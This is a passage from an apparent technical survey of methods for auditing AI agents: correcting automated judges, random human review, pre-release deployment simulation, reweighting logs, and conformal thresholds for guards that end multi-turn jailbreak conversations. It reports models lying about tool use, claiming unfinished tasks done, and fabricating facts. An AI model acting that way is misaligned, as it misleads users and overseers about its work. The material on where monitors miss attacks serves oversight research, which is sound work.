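Li also tested comparisons of two agents in which the auditor corrects the second agent's judged rate with the judge's error rates on the first. The table shows the average error of the estimated difference, in percentage points. The uncorrected τ-bench figures are calculated from the published ratios.

| Data | Uncorrected judge | Corrected with the other agent's error rates |
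|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.8 | 19.5 |
| τ-bench, airline | about 7 | 28 |
| τ-bench, retail | about 11 | 46 |

Weak judges explain part of the increase in error after correction. On SWE-bench, the judges' median Youden index was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied every error by roughly three to five. In simulations of a judge whose errors did not depend on the agent, the correction increased the error by a factor of 1.7 on average. The observed factor was 5.2, which suggests that most of the increase came from differences in the judges' errors between agents.

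A difference in agents' habits can by itself mislead an automated judge. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the database check but 17.8 points above it when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. The written policy forbids an agent to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, and the judge cited the rule in about a third of the cases where it rejected a Claude conversation that the database check had passed. The database check does not test for this rule. An auditor who cares about the rule might prefer the judge's verdicts, but they measure something different from the reference labels.

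### More judge calls and more judges

Running the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation but doesn't correct systematic mistakes. If a judge labels a success correctly 90% of the time, the majority of three independent calls is correct 97% of the time. If it labels a harder success correctly only 40% of the time, the majority is correct 35% of the time with three calls and 27% with nine. Extra calls can therefore widen the gap in the judge's accuracy between the calibration set and a new agent's harder trajectories.

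Several different judges can help more, if they make different mistakes. Ameur and colleagues show that three judges can reveal the success rate without any human labels if their errors are independent once the true outcome and the type of trajectory are known. Among trajectories of one type, let $c_{jk}$ be the covariance of the verdicts of judges $j$ and $k$, and $T$ the average product of all three verdicts' deviations from their means. Then

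$$c_{jk} = \theta(1-\theta)J_jJ_k, \qquad T = \theta(1-\theta)(1-2\theta)J_1J_2J_3.$$

If all three judges are better than chance, these equations determine $\theta$ and each judge's $J$. The method treats agreement between judges as evidence about the outcome, so it fails when they agree because they made the same mistake. The earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench found substantial dependence among judges even among trajectories with similar lengths and the same true outcome, and two of those judges used the same model. In a simulation, the average error of the three-judge estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as shared errors became more common. An estimate that used human labels for a random 10% of episodes stayed within 1 point.

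In Li's tests with real judges, combining their verdicts helped on τ-bench but not on SWE-bench, and this difference could be seen only by comparing the verdicts with reference labels. On SWE-bench, a majority vote of three judges had an average comparison error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 for single judges. On τ-bench, the judges' mistakes partly cancelled, and requiring three of four judges to accept reduced the error to 2.7 points on airline tasks and 0.5 on retail tasks.

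### Random human review

An auditor can avoid relying on old error rates by having people label a random part of the new agent's episodes. The judge still labels all of them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the judge on all $n$ episodes, and record its verdict and any useful features, such as length, as $V_i$.
2. Before drawing the sample, give each episode a known probability $\varphi(V_i)$ of human review. Every probability must be above zero.
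3. Draw each episode for review independently with its probability. Let $R_i$ be 1 if a person reviews episode $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_i$ be the correct label.
4. Predict the human label from the judge's verdict and the other features. The prediction $\hat m(V_i)$ must not use episode $i$'s own label. One way to ensure this is to divide the episodes into groups and predict each group from the others.
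5. Combine the predictions and human labels:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(V_i) + \frac{R_i}{\varphi(V_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat m(V_i)\big)\right].$$

This estimator is called augmented inverse-probability weighting. A reviewed episode that had a 10% chance of selection represents ten episodes, so its prediction error counts ten times.

The auditor has 1,000 episodes from the agent whose corrected rate was 31%. The auditor uses the old calibration data to predict a 90% chance of success after a positive verdict and a 10% chance after a negative one. People review 100 of the episodes, chosen at random. For simplicity, the table assumes that this sample exactly reflects all 1,000.

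| Judge's verdict | Episodes | Predicted success | Reviewed | Successes among reviewed | Sum of label minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 350 | 0.9 | 35 | 30 | −1.5 |
| Failure | 650 | 0.1 | 65 | 20 | +13.5 |

The predictions average 38%. The reviewed episodes add 10 × (13.5 − 1.5)/1,000, or 12 points, which gives the true 50%.

The random draw guarantees that the estimate is right on average for these 1,000 episodes, however poor the judge or the predictions are. Since $R_i$ equals 1 with probability $\varphi(V_i)$, the ratio $R_i/\varphi(V_i)$ averages 1. The prediction therefore cancels out of each term's expected value, which is $\hat m + (Y_i - \hat m) = Y_i$.

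The human labels also have to be correct, and if the claim extends beyond the episodes in the audit, those episodes have to be a random sample of the target population. Reviewers have to finish the sample they were given. If they skip the longest trajectories, the actual review probabilities differ from the planned ones and the guarantee no longer holds. The usual confidence interval is only approximately valid in small samples, and it needs the earlier corrections for clustering if several episodes share a task or repository.

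A poor judge also does little to reduce the human labeling needed. If the 1,000 episodes are a random sample, the standard error in this example is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for a random sample of 100 human labels alone. Predictions fitted to the new labels would lower it to about 4.3, and a judge that actually had 90% sensitivity and specificity would lower it to 3.3. Li found similarly small savings using a closely related estimator, with software test results in place of human labels. When two agents were compared on 80 SWE-bench tasks, using the judge narrowed the average 95% interval from 14.9 to 14.2 points. The narrower intervals contained the difference measured on all the tasks in 94.1% of comparisons, while intervals from the judge alone contained it in 80%.

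The auditor can also review uncertain episodes more often. For a fixed number of reviews, the estimate is most precise when the review probability is proportional to $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, where $m$ is the true chance of success given the verdict and features. The auditor can estimate $m$ from a first round of random reviews, and set a minimum review probability so that no single episode gets an enormous weight. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, reviewing all episodes with equal probability gave a variance only 7.7% higher than the best plan, so the simpler method may often be good enough.

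### Two simulated tests

Ameur and colleagues compared these methods in 250 simulated audits of four agents. They gave the simple correction the exact average sensitivity and specificity for the calibration trajectories, so all of its bias came from applying those averages to other trajectories.

| Method | Average absolute error (percentage points) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity and specificity for all agents | 16.8 | 1.6% |
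| Exact error rates for each type of trajectory | 1.8 | 93.9% |
| Random review, equal probabilities | 2.3 | 93.9% |
| Random review, more of the uncertain episodes | 2.1 | 95.0% |

The simple correction had a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four agents correctly. With either form of random review, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

The second row suggests another remedy, estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each type of trajectory. This works if the judge's errors depend only on the features that define the types, but it needs a great many labels. A second simulation divided trajectories into 48 cells, using four lengths, four task families and three levels of tool use. A cell counted as covered if the calibration set had at least five successes and five failures from that cell.

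| Calibration labels | Share of the new agent's episodes in covered cells | Average error with separate corrections (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20.9% | 18.8 |
| 1,200 | 42.1% | 15.8 |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 11.9 |
| 4,800 | 80.5% | 7.7 |

Random human review of 12% of the new agent's episodes had an average error of 1.8 to 2.0 points throughout. This does not show which method needs fewer labels in total, because the paper does not report the new agent's total number of episodes.

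If humans can't review the episodes that the calibration data doesn't cover, the auditor can report a range for the overall success rate. In a constructed example, 20% of episodes were of types missing from the calibration data. The success rate was 44.5% with all of these counted as failures and 64.5% with all counted as successes. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short trajectories to these episodes gave 43.1%, which is outside the possible range.

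Both comparisons are simulations, and Ameur and colleagues say a test with real agents and live judges is still needed. Li's comparison used real judges and agents. Its results support the same preference for auditing current outputs, but they show that the judge may contribute little.

### Testing a calibration before reusing it

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose testing whether a calibration still works before reusing it. They first fit a function $f$ that predicts the reference label $Y$ from a judge's score and, optionally, the length of the reply. For each new configuration of model and prompt, they collect a small sample of reference labels and test whether the average of $Y - f$ is zero. They reuse the calibration if the configuration passes, and otherwise recalibrate or decline to report an absolute score.

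One test of judge-score calibration used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five configurations. The calibration carried over to a near-copy of the original, a stronger model, and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful configuration, whose true scores were on average 0.31 below the predictions. In 50 repetitions, ordinary intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true value, while the calibrated ones did about 95% of the time. With reference labels for 5% of the data, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost. However, the reference labels came from GPT-5, and the test used replies to prompts instead of long agent trajectories.

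A test based on few reviewed episodes can easily miss a shift that matters. In the example with 1,000 episodes, the old predictions were 12 points too low on average. A test at the 5% level would detect this about a third of the time with 30 reviewed episodes and about three quarters of the time with 100. With random review, the auditor estimates the same average difference but adds it to the result whether or not it is statistically significant, and so does not have to decide whether the old calibration is good enough. The test is more attractive when a company compares many similar configurations and can reuse one calibration for most of them.

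Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes a different check, comparing the judge's Youden index between the two models before sharing a calibration. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, the index was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning sign. Gemma was 4.8 points better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equal and the difference between the indices was not statistically significant, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

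## Using records of an earlier agent to predict a new one

All the methods so far need episodes from the agent under audit. Before a company releases a new agent, none exist from real use, but there may be millions from the agent it will replace. The users and requests in these records are real, but the old agent helped create the situations.

Suppose an earlier travel-booking agent reads every date back to the customer before booking, and one customer in ten then corrects a mistake. The new agent books without asking. In the old records, any correction comes before the booking, so an auditor who gives the new agent these histories up to that point will see it book the right flight. The auditor will miss the wrong bookings that the new agent would make in its own conversations.

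### One new reply or the rest of the episode

The easiest way to use a log is to cut off a conversation after a user message, have the new agent write the next reply, and judge only that reply. This needs no simulated user. It estimates how often the new agent would fail in situations that the old agent and its users produced. Alternatively, the auditor can let the new agent continue to the end of the episode, with a working environment and a person or model playing the user. This also covers situations that the new agent creates after the cut, but everything before the cut still comes from the old agent.

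Some evaluations assume that a logged episode would have continued the same way if another model had taken over. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested this assumption on SWE-bench Verified with two small language models, of 4 and 14 billion parameters. For each logged run, Gonuguntla went back to a point 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the environment by rerunning the recorded commands, and let either the same model or the other one finish the task. The table shows the average share of the remaining logged actions that came before the new run first differed from the log.

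| Logged run and takeover point | Same model continues | Other model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, at 30% | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Smaller model, at 70% | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Larger model, at 30% | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| Larger model, at 70% | 85.8% | 39.4% |

After an early change of model, more than 90% of the logged actions belonged to a course of events that no longer happened. Even the same model often departed from its own log, although Gonuguntla used the setting meant to make outputs repeatable. Some of these departures may not have mattered, because the comparison counts any change in a command's wording as a difference.

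Gonuguntla also predicted the result of each switched run from the second model's own logged run on the same task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the actual result was a success. The models solved at most 3% of the tasks in their original runs, so the experiment provides very little evidence about outcomes.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI regenerates single replies on a large scale before it releases a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

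1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a judge's instructions for each kind, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

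The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It excludes business customers, OpenAI's coding product and conversations with attached files. It uses GPT-5 Thinking as a judge to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. All rates are per reply, not per conversation.

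For nine of the 20 categories, OpenAI also had an older test called Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Over three releases, these categories give 27 changes in rate, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts 7 (54%). Both were right on seven and wrong on one, so the difference comes from the other five. Three of those five concern extremism, where Challenging Prompts gave no prediction because its prompts produced no violations with any of the models. Over all 27 changes, Deployment Simulation was right on 20 and Challenging Prompts on 16.

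The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest part of the study, because Williams and colleagues registered them without knowing the results. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The main results use the second set.

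The registered tests support the simulation less strongly than the 92% figure does. The first compared the simulation with the assumption that every rate would stay at GPT-5.2's level. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). The second compared it with rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, and the simulation was more accurate in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat that result as confirmatory, because they had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. For the forecasts made before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

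The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies. The error factor is the larger of the forecast and the actual rate, divided by the smaller.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
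| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed a lot, as with lying about tools, but when little changed, the old rate was often the better forecast.

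### Sources of error in the forecasts

Williams and colleagues separated the effect of mismatched histories from other errors by having GPT-5.4 also regenerate replies to its own conversations. Because these histories are its own, any difference from the real rate comes from the simulation itself, for example from tools that respond differently. The simulation caused the largest errors. When they compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own histories with its replies to GPT-5.2's histories, the largest error was only a factor of about 2.5.

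This is good evidence that the old histories were an adequate substitute in ordinary chat, because GPT-5.4's own conversations reflect the effects of its earlier replies. It does not conflict with Gonuguntla's result, because forecasting a rate requires the old and new histories to be similar as a group, even if individual conversations take different courses. The evidence does not extend to agents that take hundreds of steps, or to a new model that people use very differently. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

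They also warn that new tools, world events and the time of year can change the traffic. In the typical category, the rate varied more over time under a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They suggest drawing histories from the most recent conversations.

Rare failures are harder to predict. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues propose sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling, but this would not reveal failures that depend on abilities the old model lacked.

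OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a later use of the method with a simple improvement. It compares simulated rates for GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated rates for GPT-5.5 on the same kind of histories, rather than with GPT-5.5's real rates, so errors that affect both simulations tend to cancel. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error factor was 1.2. However, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation. An auditor who wants to check a forecast therefore has to keep the version of the simulation that produced it.

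### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent's reply can involve hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the audit is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model, GPT-5.4, to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a GPT-5.4 coding agent and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each.

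The simulator had access to four sources of information: the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only connections to network services. In a test of its realism, another GPT-5.4 model compared a real and a simulated version of the same turn and tried to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the model would pick the simulated version 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these sources and 49.5% when the simulator had all four.

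A score near 50% shows only that this particular model could not tell the difference, not that the failure rates are right. OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 redo its own turns, and the misbehaviour rates were only just within the error bars of the real ones. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original run is less useful to the simulator when the new agent takes a very different path. Those are the cases where a new agent is most likely to surprise its developers.

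OpenAI has continued to use the method for coding agents, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast based on internal coding traffic. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, this simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks, and Astra produced roughly half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside auditors seldom have access to a company's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute called WildChat, which contains one million conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They sampled about 100,000 conversations at random and had newer models rewrite the last reply in each. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. WildChat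 also predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some errors were much larger than these averages. In a comparison that also included two older models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the error factors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat conversations are a poor substitute for the records of a tool-using agent because about two thirds of them contain at most two user messages.

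Sheahan and Carroll state that with 100,000 conversations, a true rate of 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. This is the 3/n bound in reverse:

$$1 - (1 - 0.00003)^{100{,}000} \approx 95\%.$$

Like that bound, it requires independent conversations. The random draw makes them independent for a claim about the WildChat collection itself, but perhaps not for a claim about users in general, because one person can contribute many conversations and many people can paste in the same prompt. If the conversations came in groups of ten that always fail or succeed together, the probability of seeing a failure would fall to 26%, and the true failure rate would have to be 0.03% for a 95% chance of seeing one. The judge also has to recognise the failures. If it misses half of them, the required rate doubles.

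The larger study, by Williams and colleagues, relies on a similar assumption. They conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour appeared in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. Their calculation treats about 700,000 sampled replies as independent and assumes that the automatic search finds every kind that appears at least ten times.

### Reweighting logged trajectories

An auditor can also estimate the new agent's failure rate without generating anything, by giving more weight to the logged episodes that the new agent would have been more likely to produce. Let $h_t$ be the history before action $a_t$, and let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ be the probabilities with which the two agents choose that action. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. If the environment and the users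 respond to a given history in the same way whichever agent produced it, their probabilities cancel, and the trajectory's weight is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

If $Y_i$ is 1 for a failed episode and 0 otherwise, the average of $w_iY_i$ over the logged episodes is an unbiased estimate of the new agent's failure rate. Each ratio accounts for the whole history, so the steps within an episode may depend on each other in any way. The same kind of ratio can adjust a conformal threshold after a distribution shift.

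The difficulty is the loss of precision. The effective sample size of $n$ weighted episodes is about $n$ divided by the average of $w^2$. Suppose that at every step the old agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the new agent chooses the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Each ratio is then 1.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, and its square averages

$$\frac{1.2^2 + 0.8^2}{2} = 1.04.$$

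Over $T$ steps, the average squared episode weight, $w^2$, is $1.04^T$, which is 7.1 for 50 steps and about 2,550 for 200. So 10,000 logged episodes count as about 1,400 if each has 50 steps, but only about four if each has 200. A 200-step episode with 100 ratios of 1.2 and 100 of 0.8 has a weight of 0.017, while one with 120 ratios of 1.2 and 80 of 0.8 has a weight of 56, so a few unusual episodes determine the estimate.

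*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem after the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that in the worst case, the number of trajectories needed doubles with each additional step. The same is true of the common variant that divides by the sum of the weights to stabilize the estimate. Another variant weights each step's score only by the ratios up to that step, but this doesn't help if the auditor scores only the final outcome, because the weight on that score still includes every ratio.

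Real agents can differ much more than 60 to 40. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of language-model agents on four benchmarks and found trajectory weights spanning 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. When the weights were divided by their sum, the estimate often depended on a single trajectory. The auditor also needs the old agent's action probabilities, which many providers do not release.

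An alternative is to train a simulator of the environment on the logs and let the new agent act in it. In the reported tests, the simulator's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the agents' true scores. But most of these tests ranked one agent against versions of itself that took more and more random actions, an easy ordering to get right. Even when the ranking is correct, the estimated success rates may be inaccurate.

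Another way to avoid the long product is to evaluate one turn at a time. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes each of a health coach's replies only by its tool and style, and weights each turn separately. At most 0.29% of the weights reached the limit of 50. As with regenerating a single reply, the drawback is that the histories still come from the old coach, and the paper does not claim to estimate the value of whole conversations.

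### Actions that the old agent never took

Reweighting cannot make up for an action that is missing from the logs. Suppose the old agent passed every refund on to staff, while the new agent will issue refunds itself in 10% of conversations. In the other 90%, the reweighted logs give a failure rate of 2%. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 1.8%, if no refund conversation fails, to 11.8%, if they all do. More conversations with the old agent would not narrow this range.

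In short episodes, the auditor can detect such a gap because the weights average 0.9 instead of 1. In long episodes, the average is too noisy for this check. Dividing by the sum of the weights hides the gap and gives an overall rate of 2%.

The remedy is to collect new episodes where the logs are thin. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call these episodes probes and propose a method, CAD, for choosing them. It replaces the product of ratios with a single weight for each combination of a situation $s$ and an action $a$. Let $d_{\text{new}}(s,a)$ be the share of the new agent's steps that consist of action $a$ in situation $s$, with later steps counting for less, and let $q(s,a)$ be the same share in the logs and probes together. The weight is $d_{\text{new}}/q$, and CAD chooses the probes to minimise

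$$\Psi = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}.$$

$\Psi$ is the average squared weight, so $n/\Psi$ is again an effective sample size. For example, suppose the old agent issued a refund in 1% of 1,000 conversations and the new agent will do so in 50%. With one decision per conversation, $\Psi$ is 0.5²/0.99 + 0.5²/0.01, or about 25, so the logs count as only 40 conversations. Adding 100 conversations with the new agent raises the effective sample size to 227. Adding 100 probes that all end in a refund instead raises it to 396, because the logs already contain many conversations without a refund.

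In practice, the auditor does not know these shares in advance. CAD therefore works in rounds, of which the experiments used three:

1. Estimate from all the data so far which situation follows each action.
2. Calculate how often the new agent would reach each situation and what it would do there.
3. Find the probe behaviour with the smallest $\Psi$. A probe can reach a situation only through the ones that lead to it, which limits the choice.
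4. Run this round's probes and add them to the data.

After the last round, the auditor estimates the new agent's average score from all logs and probes. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the estimate's error that holds even when the auditor chooses later probes based on earlier ones. The proof assumes that the auditor knows the new agent's action probabilities and that the next situation depends only on the current situation and action.

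The tests of CAD used a grid with 15 squares, a simulated moon landing, and a driving agent in a simulator with recorded traffic. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of the estimated score. The grid and landing errors are square roots of the published values. The true score was 3.02 on the grid and about 14 for the landing.

| Test | Logs | Probes | Logs only | Random probes | New agent as probe | CAD |
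|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Grid | 100 | 200 | 2.97 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Landing | 1,000 | 50 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Landing | 1,000 | 200 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 200 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Driving | 500 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

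CAD helps most when the auditor can make only a few probes. With more probes, running the new agent itself works about as well on the grid and in the driving test. The comparison omits the simplest method, averaging the new agent's own runs and ignoring the logs.

None of these agents is a language model. A language-model agent acts on its whole history, so almost every situation is unique and the auditor has to group histories by a few features, such as whether the customer has proved their identity. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that weights based on situations do not always give a more precise estimate than the full product. If the old and new agents' histories within a group lead to different results, grouping can also cause an error that more data will not remove. For continuous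 situations, Li and colleagues' proof requires the auditor to fix the groups in advance, but their algorithm forms them from the same logs it then uses for the estimate.

An auditor can apply the same principle to a language-model agent without the full method by listing the tools and actions missing from the logs and testing those separately. If 8 of 100 test conversations with a refund fail, the estimate for the agent above becomes 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8%, or 2.6%. The auditor has to estimate the 10% share of refund conversations from runs of the new agent, because the old logs contain no information about it.

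## Setting a threshold for stopping or escalating an episode

An auditor may also have to decide when a monitor should interrupt an agent. The monitor scores every turn or step, and when a score crosses a threshold, the company stops the episode or passes it to a person. The auditor sets the threshold using past episodes and wants to state an error rate for new ones, even though turns within an episode depend on one another.

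Conformal calibration can set the threshold if it treats each episode as one observation. Standard conformal methods do not cover trajectories in which each step depends on the history, as Lin and colleagues point out, and error rates set step by step do not carry over to the whole task. The calibration therefore needs a single number for each episode that accounts for every moment at which the monitor could have acted. These numbers must be exchangeable across episodes, but the turns within an episode need not be.

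*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model plans the robot's next step, and the robot asks whenever the conformal set of possible steps contains more than one option. The aim is to reach a chosen rate of task success with as little human help as possible.

### Conf-Guard: calibrating on whole conversations

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, use this idea to defend a chatbot against users who try to obtain harmful content over several turns. After the model writes its reply in turn $t$, but before the user sees it, a guard computes a safety score $s_t$ from the conversation so far. Low scores indicate danger. If $s_t$ is at or below the threshold $\lambda$, the guard withholds the reply and ends the conversation. The last turn whose reply the user sees is then

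$$\tau(\lambda) = \min\{t : s_t \le \lambda\} - 1,$$

or the final turn if the score never falls that low. Let $\tau^*$ be the last turn before the first harmful reply, or the final turn if no reply is harmful. The guard acts in time if $\tau(\lambda) \le \tau^*$.

To choose the threshold, the developer needs $n$ past malicious conversations with a label for every turn. If the guard should act in time in a share $\gamma$ of malicious conversations, such as 95%, the developer takes the lowest threshold that meets the condition in this formula:

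$$\hat\lambda = \inf\Big\{\lambda : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big(\tau_i(\lambda) \le \tau_i^*\big) \ge \frac{n+1}{n}\,\gamma\Big\}.$$

In other words, the threshold has to stop at least $(n+1)\gamma$ of the $n$ past conversations in time. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a new malicious conversation,

$$P\big(\tau_{n+1}(\hat\lambda) \le \tau_{n+1}^*\big) \ge \gamma,$$

provided that it is exchangeable with the past ones and that the developer chose the scoring method without using any of them.

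Each conversation has a critical threshold, the lowest value of $\lambda$ that would stop it in time. This is the lowest score up to and including the first harmful reply. Suppose a conversation has the scores 7, 4, 5 and 2, and the first harmful reply comes in turn 3. With a threshold of 4, the conversation would end in turn 2, before the harmful reply, but with a threshold of 3 it would end only in turn 4, after the user has seen it. The critical threshold is therefore 4, however the four scores depend on each other. If the conversations are exchangeable, the new conversation's critical threshold is equally likely to take any rank among the critical thresholds, as in ordinary split conformal calibration.

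The past conversations ran to their end, while the guard will cut new ones short. This difference does not matter as long as the guard does not influence a conversation before it acts, because the score in turn $t$ uses only what has happened up to that turn.

The calibration has to include the stopping rule. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes a system in which several language models debate a question and stop as soon as the conformal set contains a single answer. The coverage theorem applies to a fixed number of rounds, so the results with early stopping are only empirical. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead gives each turn its own threshold and share of the permitted error, and learns the thresholds jointly.

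### The minimum number of calibration episodes

As in ordinary conformal calibration, a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration conversations, and with exactly 19, the threshold must stop all of them in time. With 99, it must stop 95 and may miss four. With 18, it would have to stop at least 0.95 × 19 = 18.05 conversations, which is more than there are, so the formula sets $\hat\lambda$ to infinity. The guard then ends every conversation before the first reply, which preserves the guarantee but makes the chatbot useless.

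These must be conversations that the guard should stop. If an agent fails in 1% of its ordinary episodes, an auditor needs about 1,900 episodes to collect 19 failures. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by producing attacks on purpose, but then the guarantee covers real attacks only if they resemble the produced ones.

### Attacks stopped and harmless conversations refused

In four of the six datasets, one language model played the attacker and another played the chatbot. In the other two, human testers wrote the attacks and a model wrote the replies. Each source had a default version and a "high-compliance" version, in which the chatbot's instructions made it easier to mislead. The first four datasets each had 416 malicious conversations for calibration, and the other two had 178 and 168. The models labeled their own messages. Three people checked a sample from three of the datasets and agreed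 with 95.5% of the labels on average. The guarantee is relative to these labels, so the guard can miss harmful replies that were labeled harmless.

The safety score combined the output of an existing classifier of harmful text with a measure of how much a reply differed from replies in harmless conversations. Zhang and colleagues tested 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and timing of the check, and found no violation of the guarantee beyond chance variation.

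The theorem does not limit how many harmless conversations the guard ends (false refusals). The table shows how many attacks the guard stopped when it ended 5% of harmless conversations. For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the classifier and the way of combining scores.

| Dataset | Guaranteed level $\gamma$ | Attacks with no harmful reply shown |
|---|---|---|
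| GPT, high-compliance | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT, default | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemini, high-compliance | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| Gemini, default | 73.5% | 89.9% |
| Human attacks, high-compliance | 44.5% | 52.8% |
| Human attacks, default | 57.5% | 80.2% |

The levels in this table are the points at which false refusals reached 5% in the test results. In practice, a developer has to fix $\gamma$ in advance and accept whatever false refusal rate follows.

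A 95% guarantee was practical only on the GPT datasets. On human attacks against the high-compliance chatbot, even the best version tested let through 19% of attacks when it refused 15% of harmless conversations. A 95% guarantee on those attacks would require refusing even more harmless conversations.

The right-hand column also counts attacks that the chatbot resisted without help as successes for the guard. In the default dataset with human attacks, only about 51% of attacks produced a harmful reply when no guard intervened. A guard could therefore reach 95% overall by stopping about 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

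### When are conversations exchangeable?

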